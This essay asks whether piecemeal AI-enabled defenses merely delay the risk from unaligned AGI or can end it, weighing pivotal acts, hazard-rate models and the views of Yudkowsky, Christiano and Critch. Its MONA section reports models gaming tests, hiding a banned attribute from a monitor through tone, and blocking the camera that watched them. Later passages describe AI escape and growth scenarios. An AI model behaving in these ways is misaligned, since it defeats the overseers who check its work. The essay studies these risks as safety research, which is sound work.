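# Whether Piecemeal Defenses Only Delay the Risk from Unaligned AGI or Can Help End It

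## Delaying a risk and ending it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. An unaligned AGI has goals that conflict with what people want and would act on them if it could. Many researchers think such a system could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and nobody yet has a dependable method for keeping a much more capable AI aligned. In the meantime, some researchers would use AI to develop defenses against one danger at a time. Others argue that this postpones the catastrophe without preventing it.

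A narrow (or piecemeal) defense blocks one route to catastrophe but does not stop anyone from building an unaligned AGI. For example, an AI system might search widely used software for security flaws so that engineers can patch them before an attacker finds them. It might scan hospital records and wastewater samples for the first signs of a new epidemic. Or it might screen orders to DNA-synthesis companies and hold back any sequence that would help someone build a pathogen. Each of these defenses makes a particular attack harder, whether the attacker is a person or a machine.

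The rival idea is the pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, uses the term for a single action that changes the situation decisively for the better, for instance by preventing anyone from building unaligned AGI. According to the term's reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, a pivotal act must make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because otherwise almost any project could qualify through a chain of reasoning, such as that AI causes unemployment, unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility feeds an arms race. An action that is only one of many influences on an outcome does not qualify.

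An analogy on LessWrong compares the situation to a deck of cards in which a few aces stand for superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. Red aces turn out well and black aces turn out badly. The dealer keeps turning over cards until an ace appears or another card permanently ends the deal. A joker that permanently keeps aces from appearing matters enormously, as does a card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. A card that slows the deal by 1%, or removes a card that is not an ace, does not matter nearly as much.

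Software patches and DNA screening look like minor measures. Yet the same page counts one event as pivotal even though it would not solve the problem by itself. In that example, a limited AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they could do centuries of unhurried work while only weeks passed outside. Even the strict definition therefore includes an event that only buys time, if people can do enough with that time.

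### Work that an overseer can judge

Narrow defenses became a candidate plan because what people can safely ask of an AI is limited. One way to work within this limit is to look for a pivotal act that an AI could perform without the abilities that would make it dangerous. LessWrong treats this as the central question about limited AI and warns that it is hard, since most interesting tasks seem to need general intelligence. The other way is to start from a safety method and ask what work an AI could do under it. One family of methods produces an approval-bounded AI, which developers train to take only steps that a human overseer judges good in advance, so that its plans stay within what the overseer can evaluate.

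Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind worked out the standard example in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent collects rewards over a sequence of steps, and training strengthens any early step that led to high reward later. Agents discover long plans this way, including plans to cheat. MONA credits each step only for its own reward, so the optimization is short-sighted. The foresight comes from the overseer, who scores each step before seeing its outcome by predicting how useful it will be for the rest of the task. An ordinary agent in state *s* picks the action *a* that maximizes *r*(*s*, *a*) plus the expected sum of all later rewards. A MONA agent maximizes only *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*), the immediate reward plus the overseer's approval. It can still carry out long plans, but training teaches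 it only plans whose steps looked good to a person beforehand.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three small settings. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code.

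In the loan experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing identical finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, that model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same. In the remaining setting, a toy grid, an agent could double its reward by pushing a block in front of the camera monitoring it, and only agents that optimized over many steps learned to do so.

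A follow-up test showed that the protection depends on judging steps before their results are known. When the researchers let a frozen model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval score, the hidden nationality came back. Requiring approval in advance also limits the agent to steps that look good beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make it difficult or impossible to reach Move 37, the play in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that top Go players first took for a blunder, because the foresight behind it surprised every human who saw it.

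The bound is human judgment, and an overseer can often recognize a good plan that she could not have devised. She could also hand the scoring to a research team or a prediction market if she were willing to trust them. Even within that bound, an agent can cheat in a single step, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers, so people have to keep the steps small enough to evaluate. MONA also removes only the incentive to cheat that training would otherwise create, and a model might have picked up a motive to cheat from another source. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They meant it for later AI with strongly superhuman abilities, whose misbehavior people could no longer reliably detect.

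Defensive work suits an approval-bounded AI because a competent person can see the value of each step before anyone acts on it. If the AI reports a software flaw, an engineer can reproduce the flaw and read the proposed patch, and if it reports an odd cluster of infections, a laboratory can sequence a sample. By contrast, a plan to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth would have to overcome resistance from companies and governments, probably through moves that no overseer has seen before. An overseer who could foresee why each of those moves would work might not have needed the AI. Critics go further and hold that no act weak enough to be safe could be decisive. The match between approval-bounded AI and defense is an inference from how MONA works, since Farquhar and colleagues wrote about training and proposed no plan for protecting the world.

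### Hazard rates and solution rates

A simple model makes "delay" and "end" precise. Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance per year of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the chance of surviving to a given date as exp(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over the time until then. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is exp(−*ht*). The figures that follow are illustrative because nobody has measured *h* for unaligned AGI.

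If the hazard stays at 10% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 37% and the chance of surviving fifty is under 1%. Defenses that halve the hazard raise those chances to 61% and 8%, a large benefit to anyone who hopes to be alive in ten years. But the chance of survival still tends to zero over time, so these defenses only delay the catastrophe, increasing the average wait from ten years to twenty.

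Modeling an end to the risk requires a second quantity, the solution rate *g*, which is the chance per year of reaching a lasting solution given that nobody has reached one yet. A lasting solution is a state in which the risk stops accumulating. The two usual candidates are an alignment solution, which would let people build AGI that does what they want, and a durable global restriction on building it. If *g* and *h* are constant, the chance that neither a solution nor a catastrophe has come by time *t* is exp(−(*g* + *h*)*t*). Multiplying this by *g* gives the chance per unit of time that the solution comes first, at time *t*. Adding that up over all future time gives *g*/(*g* + *h*), the total chance that the solution comes first. The formula is textbook probability, applied here to made-up rates.

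| Illustrative case | Hazard rate *h* | Solution rate *g* | Chance that a solution comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 10% | 5% | 1/3 |
| Defense halves the hazard for good | 5% | 5% | 1/2 |
| Defense halves the hazard for ten years, then fails | 5%, then 10% | 5% | 44% |
| Defense halves the hazard, complacency halves *g* | 5% | 2.5% | 1/3 |
| Any constant hazard, no progress toward a solution | any | 0 | 0 |

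Halving the hazard raises the chance of a solution from one in three to one in two because it leaves more time to find one, even though the defense contributes nothing to the solution itself. A defense that collapses after a decade still provides nearly two-thirds of that increase. But if nobody is making progress toward a solution, *g* is zero, and so is the chance of a solution, no matter how good the defense is.

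Defenses can also cancel their own benefit. Governments and companies may become complacent when there are fewer disasters, and if that complacency halves *g* along with *h*, the odds go back to one in three. This is like the slower deal in the card game, where the cards come at half the speed but the proportion of red aces stays the same.

The discussion so far has assumed a constant hazard. If the hazard keeps falling, defenses can end the risk without a separate solution. Suppose *h* starts at 10% a year and falls exponentially at a rate of 20% a year. The total hazard over all future time is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5, so the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is exp(−0.5), or 61%. With a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for just the first ten years is also 61%.

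Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that permanent survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. Cumulative risk can be infinite even if the hazard keeps falling. For example, a hazard of 0.1/(1 + *t*), with *t* in years, starts at 10% a year, drops below 1% after ten years and is near 0.1% after a hundred. Its total still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain. But the chance of surviving a thousand years is about one half, and a person could reasonably call that safe enough for now while agreeing that, strictly speaking, the risk is only delayed.

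In the paper's example, improving safety tools reduce the hazard in proportion to (1 + *t*)⁻², while riskier technology raises it in proportion to (1 + *t*)ᵏ. If *k* is below 1, the total hazard over all time is finite and humanity has a chance of lasting survival. If technology speeds up so that *k* exceeds 1, that chance drops to zero, even though the safety tools improve exactly as before. Defenses can therefore improve every year and still fail, because survival depends on how fast they improve relative to the threat.

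The length of a delay can be misleading in a similar way. A one-year delay with *g* at 0.5 a year and a ten-year delay with *g* at 0.05 both give a 39% chance of a solution, since the rate multiplied by the time is 0.5 in each case. But if the hazard of catastrophe is 10% a year during the delay, the chance that a solution arrives within the delay and before a catastrophe is 38% for the one-year delay and 26% for the ten-year delay. This advantage of faster progress explains the interest in automated alignment research, in which AI systems would do most of the work of making AI safe and might raise *g* many times over.

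The model treats the two rates as independent, though the same advance in AI might raise both. It also uses a single hazard rate, though there are many routes to catastrophe. If engineered pathogens made up 3 percentage points of a 10% hazard, even perfect DNA screening could not bring the total below 7%, and the gain might be smaller because an attacker who can choose among routes would shift to another. The model assumes that people can tell when they have a lasting solution, but a false solution that everyone trusted would make the danger worse. It also leaves out the possibility of a serious accident that humanity survives, which might frighten governments into a restriction they would not otherwise have accepted.

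### State risks, step risks and existential security

A deeper difficulty is that a hazard rate describes danger as accumulating for as long as the world stays as it is, and some dangers don't behave this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk*, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the move takes. The entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk.

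People facing a state risk have reason to get out of the state as fast as they can, while a step risk creates no presumption for or against delay. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of that part of Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI itself. If he is right, waiting adds little risk, but the step will be as dangerous in ten years as it is today unless somebody uses the time to make it safer. Writing about technology in general, Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that if each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, changing its date does not change the chance of catastrophe, and only avoiding the experiment lowers it.

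Unaligned AGI has features of both kinds of risk. A developer has to train it, so it does not arrive at random as an asteroid does. But when many developers could train it and nobody can stop them all, the chance that one of them does so this year behaves much like a state risk. That risk lasts until people either learn to build AGI safely or prevent anyone from building it. The constant *h* approximates this situation fairly well, but not one in which a single careful developer can choose when to build AGI.

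A timing rule is the better guide for that developer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the background risk of waiting against the one-off risk of launching. The best time to launch is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. Using invented numbers again, if a launch today has a 50% chance of going well and background dangers run at 1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it adds more than half a percentage point to the chance of success.

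Bostrom's model considers only people now alive and includes their background risk of death from disease and old age. This favors an earlier launch than concern for humanity's survival alone would. His finding that the best delay is longest when safety progress is intermediate to slow is useful beyond that standpoint. The best delay is shorter when progress is very fast, because a brief wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because a long wait adds almost no safety. The exception is when the initial risk is extreme and safety hardly improves at all, in which case the best choice is never to launch. Bostrom adds that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

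In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted at length in *What is existential security*, Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He defines existential risks as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or through a collapse or tyranny from which there is no recovery. He divides the task into preserving that potential, which he compares to fighting the latest fire, and protecting it, which he compares to changing institutions and norms so that fire never again poses a serious threat. A narrow defense is clearly a form of preservation, but whether enough of them could amount to protection is part of the dispute.

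Ord calculates that if humanity cut its existential risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another hundred centuries on average, which he considers a small fraction of what it should be able to achieve. If it instead kept cutting the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. As with the 20% yearly decline above, the risks add up to a finite total. He thinks such a decline may be easier than it sounds, because good institutions keep lowering risk long after they are built and because the supply of new man-made dangers may run out. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk would also be acceptable if it were small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

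People who say that narrow defenses only delay the danger expect *h* to level off, or to rise again as AI improves. Those who think enough defenses could make the world safe expect *h* to keep falling, fast enough for its total over time to stay finite. The case for buying time depends more on *g*, which reflects how close an alignment solution or a global restriction is and how much AI could speed up the work. Each side also needs a view on whether delay changes *g*, since a period with fewer incidents might give researchers and governments the years they need or remove their reason to hurry.

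## The case that narrow defenses only delay

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a long numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He wasn't writing about software patches or DNA screening in particular. He was attacking the broader hope that people could stay safe by using only weak AI, or by agreeing not to build the strong kind, and plans that rely on narrow defenses share that hope. The relevant part of his list comes down to six premises:

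1. The first time anyone runs an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, its alignment must already be right, because a failure kills everyone and nobody gets a second try.
2. The ability to build such an AI spreads over time to weaker and weaker actors.
3. If the strongest actors all hold back, they postpone the danger. They remove it only if progress in computer hardware and software stops completely, everywhere on Earth.
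4. Building a weak, safe AI does not stop anyone else from building a strong one.
5. Somebody therefore has to do something that does stop everyone else, which means a pivotal act.
6. An AI powerful enough to do that cannot be safe simply because it is weak.

If all six are true, a narrow defense does little more than delay the catastrophe. Yudkowsky argued that even if one company used its AI only for harmless work, a careless competitor such as Facebook's AI research group would still destroy the world six months later. He added that people who only wanted an object that did nothing dangerous could use a sponge. In *On AGI Ruin*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarized the reasoning by saying that AGI will arrive mostly on schedule unless a pivotal act stops it, and that every known pivotal act requires a powerful AGI.

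The premise about the first try leaves some room for defenses, because how dangerous a given AI is depends partly on the world around it. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems include an AI that can hack enough machines to build something smarter on them, and one that can get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients for microscopic machinery. In his fullest illustration, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that send back the matching proteins, a step that DNA screening is meant to block. Better defenses would therefore let people run somewhat more capable systems, survive their mistakes, and learn from them. But Yudkowsky offered the illustration as a lower bound on what such an AI could do. A smarter AI might find a route nobody had thought to block, so defenses raise the level of capability at which an AI becomes dangerous but don't eliminate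 it.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, published in August 2022, gives the views of eight team members on the whole list. Those who commented on the first-try premise mostly agreed with it. One thought a failed attempt at alignment might be less final than running an AI that nobody had tried to align, though still very likely fatal. Another said that getting alignment right on the first try might depend heavily on limiting capabilities until then. How long capabilities can be limited depends on how fast the ability to build AGI spreads.

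### How fast the price falls

Developers keep finding ways to train an AI to a given level of ability with less computation (compute). Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of *r* every year. A training run that costs *C* today then costs *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years, and its cost takes ln(*F*)/ln(*r*) years to fall by a factor of *F*. A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million, a fall by a factor of 1,000, after about 6.9/ln(*r*) years.

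| Yearly fall in compute needed | Price of a $1 billion run after two years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | $111 million | 6.3 |
| 6x | $28 million | 3.9 |
| 10x | $10 million | 3.0 |
| 16x | $3.9 million | 2.5 |
| 60x | $0.28 million | 1.7 |

Over this period, the group that could pay for the run grew from a few companies and governments to thousands of firms. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that five other actors would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. The middle column suggests how that might happen even at the slowest rate.

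These figures hold hardware prices fixed. Hardware also improves, though much more slowly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain in computation per dollar at about 1.3x a year. Including this gain shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 5.1 at the slowest rate in the table and from 1.7 to 1.6 at the fastest.

The 3x rate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only improvements to pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Three estimates quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are close, at roughly 3x or 4x a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a much higher range of 16x to 60x. It fits a line through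 the models that used training compute most efficiently between 2023 and 2025, and it also counts improvements made after pre-training.

A less direct method gives some support for a figure above 3x. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They predicted each score as σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, α reflects how widely the test's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The shared scale let them compare how much compute different models had needed to reach the same capability. Their estimate of progress was faster than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. They acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do. The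 6x and 10x rows in the table are illustrative rates between the older estimates and MIRI's range.

No row is reliable enough to treat as a forecast. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate by close to a factor of ten. The highest figures may also overstate the trend, since developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests, and newer models often use more computation to answer a question, which training costs don't include. The rates also describe how quickly it gets cheaper to match abilities that some model already has. Nobody knows what the first dangerous AGI will cost, so the starting point for that decline is unknown.

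There is better evidence that the leaders are close together. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. That puts OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI within a year of one another, and probably only a few months apart. This supports the claim that several actors will soon follow the first, but these are all enormous companies, so the claim about weak actors has to rest on the falling price.

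A weak actor also needs access to whatever made training cheaper. Yudkowsky assumed that researchers would keep publishing better algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may have come from better data, which a company can keep secret. Competitors can partly get around that secrecy by training on the leading model's answers, but because of it their training costs could still fall more slowly than those of the company that discovered the improvement.

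### Stopping hardware, software or both

The arithmetic also bears on Yudkowsky's demand to halt both hardware and software progress. Suppose hardware improves 1.3x a year and software 3x, and governments freeze only one of them. If they freeze hardware, the price of the billion-dollar run falls to $1 million after 6.3 years, just over a year later than with no freeze. If they freeze software, it takes 26 years. Neither freeze removes the deadline, as he said, but 26 years is a long time in a field this young, and calling it "only a delay" does little to help people decide whether they should want it.

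Hardware is probably easier to freeze than software. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on whether governments could hold back computing, chip production depends on a small number of expensive plants that a state could regulate or attack, although a small terrorist group could not. Software progress comes from researchers who can work almost anywhere. According to the 2025 work on verifying AI agreements, AI systems may take over much of that research fairly early, which would make it even faster. Because researchers test their ideas by training models, a hardware freeze would also slow software somewhat, so the 6.3-year figure is probably too short for that case.

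The same calculation shows why a single defense delays attackers only briefly when prices fall exponentially. Suppose patches and screening rules force an attacker to use an AI that costs ten times as much to train. If the price falls 3x a year, the attacker can afford that AI about two years later. At 16x the defense holds for ten months, and at 60x for less than seven. To hold attackers off permanently, defenders would have to raise the price of a successful attack every year by at least as large a factor as progress lowers it. The calculation supports the critics on defenses that only raise the amount of intelligence an attacker needs. But a flaw that engineers have truly removed stays removed however cheap AI becomes, and some attacks may have a cost that cheaper AI barely changes.

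### What the strict definition keeps out

Critics' second complaint is that narrow defenses draw effort away from harder research. LessWrong keeps its definition of a pivotal act strict partly to protect that research. Its reference page gives an example in which a funder offers grants for AI safety. Researchers may be tempted to write about robot trucks and unemployment because they know they can finish such a paper, whereas work on keeping a self-modifying AI's goals stable might lead nowhere.

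Another of the page's examples is closer to a narrow defense. It describes an AI sealed in so tightly that it can only report whether particular theorems, chosen in advance, have machine-checked proofs. The AI would be very safe, and it would help mathematicians, whose work might in turn help with alignment. But mathematical progress has many other sources, so the AI would make one contribution among many and leave the world in the same danger as before. Someone who holds this view would regard an AI that finds software flaws in the same way. It contributes to computer security, which contributes to stability, but meanwhile other laboratories go on training larger models. Similarly, the page remarks that companies may well build voice assistants before they build AGI, but that doing so does nothing to prevent AGI from coming later.

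This warning is about priorities and doesn't establish that small contributions are worthless. In the page's card game, a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% isn't pivotal, yet the page describes it as highly desirable. The page also acknowledges that nobody would need to distinguish pivotal from ordinary acts if people could reliably quantify how much each project improves the odds. Since they can't, the strict definition serves as a rule of thumb against self-deception. It gives funders a reason to examine claims about narrow defenses skeptically and to keep funding work on alignment itself, but not to refuse a cheap defense that adds one percentage point. It also doesn't address how much fifty such defenses might improve the odds together.

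### Ten years without chip factories

A forum exchange from late 2021 shows how much the length of a delay matters. One participant proposed launching a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth, a crude pivotal act that would need no advanced AI. Yudkowsky answered that this would be a big event but not a pivotal one. A generation later, he argued, people would have rebuilt the factories and be back in the same position, or algorithms would have improved so much that the old server farms could run AGI. He wrote that the situation would be different from today's but not obviously better.

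The other participant was unconvinced. He argued that someone who expects AI to kill everyone within six months to two years should consider ten extra years decisive, because they would multiply the time available for solving alignment by five to twenty. He then asked whether anything except solving alignment could count as pivotal.

In Yudkowsky's example of something that would count, tiny machines melt every large collection of the graphics chips used to train AI and prevent anyone from networking more than one such chip again. This would suspend AGI development indefinitely, until somebody chose to unlock it. He did not present it as a realistic plan. The two cases differ in who controls when the delay ends. When the factories are rebuilt, the delay ends whether or not anyone has solved alignment, but the people who control the machines could wait until alignment was solved.

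His point about old server farms is also stronger than it may look. If software kept improving 3x a year for a decade with no new chips, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 59,000, so machines that had been tens of thousands of times too weak would become powerful enough. Ten years is a long time to assume a trend will continue, and researchers who had lost their chip supply, in countries recovering from nuclear explosions, would surely make slower progress. But alignment researchers would be living in those countries too, so their work would probably also slow.

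So the arithmetic favored neither side. The value of ten years depends on the solution rate, which Yudkowsky is pessimistic about. He has written that alignment would be solvable with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that current methods will fail in the time available.

The critics' own reference page also implies that time can decide the outcome, since it counts uploading the fifty researchers as pivotal. An older version went further, listing the prevention of all hostile superintelligences as pivotal and saying that in the nice case this prevention would be only temporary.

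At 10,000 times normal speed, the uploaded researchers would do ten years of thinking in under nine hours. They would also be the only people with that advantage, which may matter more than the amount of time. An attack on chip factories would give the same ten years to every laboratory, including those that want to build AGI as fast as possible. Narrow defenses have the same weakness. If better software security prevents a disaster in 2030, alignment researchers gain working time, but so do the developers they are trying to stay ahead of. Extra time helps when safety work gains on the work that makes AI more capable. A defense could make that happen if it came with AI tools for alignment researchers or a rule that slowed the largest training runs.

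### Whether only a dangerous AI could stop the others

By definition, a narrow defense doesn't prevent anyone from building AGI, so the fourth premise is close to a truism. The more disputed claim is that a pivotal act is necessary and that only a dangerously powerful AI could perform one. Yudkowsky writes, "There are no pivotal weak acts." His standard example of a strong enough act is having an AI burn all the world's graphics chips. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required, knowing that nobody would want to do it. His example of a weak act is having an AI explain science to people on social media, which might be pleasant but wouldn't stop any competitor from building AGI.

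Yudkowsky's evidence is mostly that people have looked for a weak act and not found one. The objection in the forum exchange was that, by this reasoning, nobody could invent anything, since every invention is something people had previously failed to find. A defender of his position replied that ordinary innovation can build on earlier innovation and take as long as it needs, while a pivotal act has to work with roughly the knowledge people have now, and before somebody builds AGI. That reply answers the comparison with inventions, but a search by a small community is still weak evidence about acts that would depend on government action, which few of its members could test.

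Yudkowsky's claim also applies only to acts that people cannot already carry out without AI. He argued that people cannot stop every AGI project today because other actors of about the same strength don't want them to, so the AI must be powerful enough to overcome those actors. If the major governments agreed to stop, the AI would need much less power, and a weak one might be enough to help them inspect chip factories or detect secret training runs. MIRI itself has since turned toward an international treaty. The sixth premise is therefore partly a judgment about politics. It is convincing if governments will never cooperate, but much less so if a frightening incident or a persuasive demonstration could change their minds.

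In their commentary, the DeepMind researchers listed the need for a pivotal act among the claims they disagreed with most. They accepted that somebody must end the period of acute risk, but most thought it unlikely that a small group must end it in one decisive move. One wrote that an AGI would be better used to help people adopt stronger restrictions, understand the risk of misalignment or improve alignment methods. The same researcher thought that most of the world would support not building an extremely ambitious AGI, so the small group imposing its will on everyone else was more likely to be the one trying to build it.

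The team was split on whether narrow AI is insufficient. One member agreed because narrow AI "doesn't end the risk period", and another agreed assuming that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI. A third disagreed because narrow AI might help people cooperate. Two more disagreed on principle, saying researchers ought to work on reducing the risk with fairly narrow systems, though they considered this an unsolved problem. The team was also split on whether cooperation is possible. One of the unsure members thought a worldwide agreement would be very difficult, but that the Western labs might be able to agree among themselves, which could be enough to gain time or even end the danger.

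These are the opinions of eight people from one company, recorded in 2022. Some rated summaries instead of the original arguments, and they admitted that a single score had mixed up whether a statement was true with how much it mattered. Their answers still show how a reader can reject the argument. Several thought a weak pivotal act impossible if "pivotal act" means a sudden move that stops all other AGI projects, but denied that the world needs such a move. The alignment researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano reject the framing for similar reasons.

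Yudkowsky concedes that his own position also has a problem. In the exchange about melting chips, a participant predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team responsible and seize its AI. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see how anyone could get into a position to carry out such an act in anything like the present world, even if somebody solved alignment first. He considered this problem less hopeless than alignment but had no solution to it. The argument against narrow defenses can therefore be right even if nobody has a workable alternative, in which case a delay looks much better than no delay.

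### Time pressure after the rivals are gone

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* that even a successful pivotal act might buy less time than its designers hoped. His scenario gives the designers nearly everything they could want. A group of people has enhanced its own intelligence over several generations, trying each new method on only a quarter of its members in case of side effects. They build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from all competing projects. This AI keeps them sane and guarantees that any later AI they build will pursue exactly the goal they choose for it. If a majority votes for it, the limited AI will launch that later AI, which would then run the world. A majority can also take away a member's vote.

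The group plans to spend a very long time examining its options. Then the newest and cleverest generation notices that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they can vote to exclude it from the decision, so it has a reason to hurry. A popular proposal for the final AI's goal already exists, and nobody has found a serious flaw in it. The newest generation is more persuasive than anyone else, and it can truthfully tell the others that waiting is risky because the next enhancement might change somebody's values. The group launches the AI before anyone has analyzed its goal properly.

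Cederborg worries that the goal could contain a flaw that ordinary people would have found with more time. He cites a version of "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for deriving an AI's goal from what people would want if they had thought about it more. That version would give a large amount of extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake. The flaw went unnoticed for years, although the proposal was prominent. People who are good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal may also be no better than anyone else at seeing what is wrong with the goal, just as an engineer who can land a person on the Moon may be poor at predicting how the landing will change society.

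The story is elaborate, and Cederborg acknowledges that every added detail makes it less likely. He uses it as a counterexample to the claim that there will certainly be plenty of time later, and he concludes that researchers should start examining proposed goals now. The same post gives a simpler case that doesn't involve uploaded minds. Suppose that a country may launch its AI only after a two-thirds vote in a referendum, and that 70% of voters support one goal today but that share falls by half a percentage point a year. The supporters have less than seven years before they can no longer win the vote. Even without a foreign competitor, they have a reason to launch before they are confident that the goal is safe.

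One commenter objected that an act isn't pivotal if it fails to buy ample time. Another replied that the uploaded researchers in the reference page's example might also fail. Under either usage, every plan for buying time has the same practical difficulty. Ending the race with outside competitors doesn't settle who may decide when to stop waiting, and the people with that power may have their own reasons to use it early.

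## The case that many defenses can add up to lasting safety

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism. He agrees that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that governments would find it hard to agree not to build powerful AI. But he thinks the idea of a pivotal act is misguided, because aligned AI systems could greatly reduce the risk without any one action being decisive. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively.

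Better alignment research would raise the solution rate, and so would a demonstration that persuaded governments to restrict AI. Using up free energy would lower the hazard rate. Suppose that these efforts together, with no single event accounting for the change, double the earlier illustrative solution rate from 5% to 10% a year and halve the hazard rate from 10% to 5%. The chance that a solution comes first then rises from one in three to two in three.

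### Using up the free energy

Christiano uses "free energy", the physics term for energy available to do work, as a metaphor for anything an AI could exploit to grow quickly. An unaligned AI that escapes from its developer might begin as a stolen copy on a few rented servers. To threaten humanity, it would need more computers, more money and better technology. In a world with few capable AIs, it could get all of these easily. It could use security flaws to take over millions of computers, do well-paid remote work for less than people charge, and pursue promising ideas that scientists have not had time to try.

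Now suppose that aligned AIs have been working for several years before the escape. They have helped engineers fix the flaws, competition from them has driven down the price of remote work, and their owners have already developed the promising ideas. The escaped AI can still earn money and do research, but so can everyone else, and its resources grow at about the same rate as the rest of the economy.

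How soon an AI could match the rest of the world's resources depends on how much faster it grows. With no growth advantage, a smaller AI never catches up. An AI that starts with a millionth of the world's resources needs to double in size relative to everyone else about twenty times. That takes about twenty months if it doubles every month, but two centuries if it doubles once a decade, which gives people plenty of time to notice and shut it down.

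All this depends on aligned AIs reaching the opportunities first. Christiano thinks they will because he expects AI to improve gradually. By the time one system could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he thinks, slightly weaker systems will have either killed people in more mundane ways or radically advanced human research. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities throughout training, because developers constantly train systems to do impressive things, and this training would select against a system that held back. He agrees that events would go much as Yudkowsky describes if someone suddenly obtained an extraordinarily powerful unaligned AI.

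However, his own forecast leaves little time. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to having transformed it beyond recognition within years, possibly months. Aligned AIs might identify every vulnerable hospital computer in that time, but hospitals would still have to install the fixes.

Limiting an AI's growth also doesn't prevent it from destroying things. An AI with a thousandth of the world's resources couldn't outcompete humanity, but it might be able to release a pathogen. Aligned AIs also won't take opportunities that require theft or blackmail, so some will remain for an AI that will steal or blackmail. Using up the free energy therefore works best against an AI that tries to accumulate power before it acts, and other defenses are needed against one that attacks while it is small.

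### Many institutions instead of one

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI weak enough to be safe could not stop every other AGI project by itself. He concludes that no single company or government should try. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposes a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions take separate steps that together produce an equally decisive outcome. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a similar idea a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

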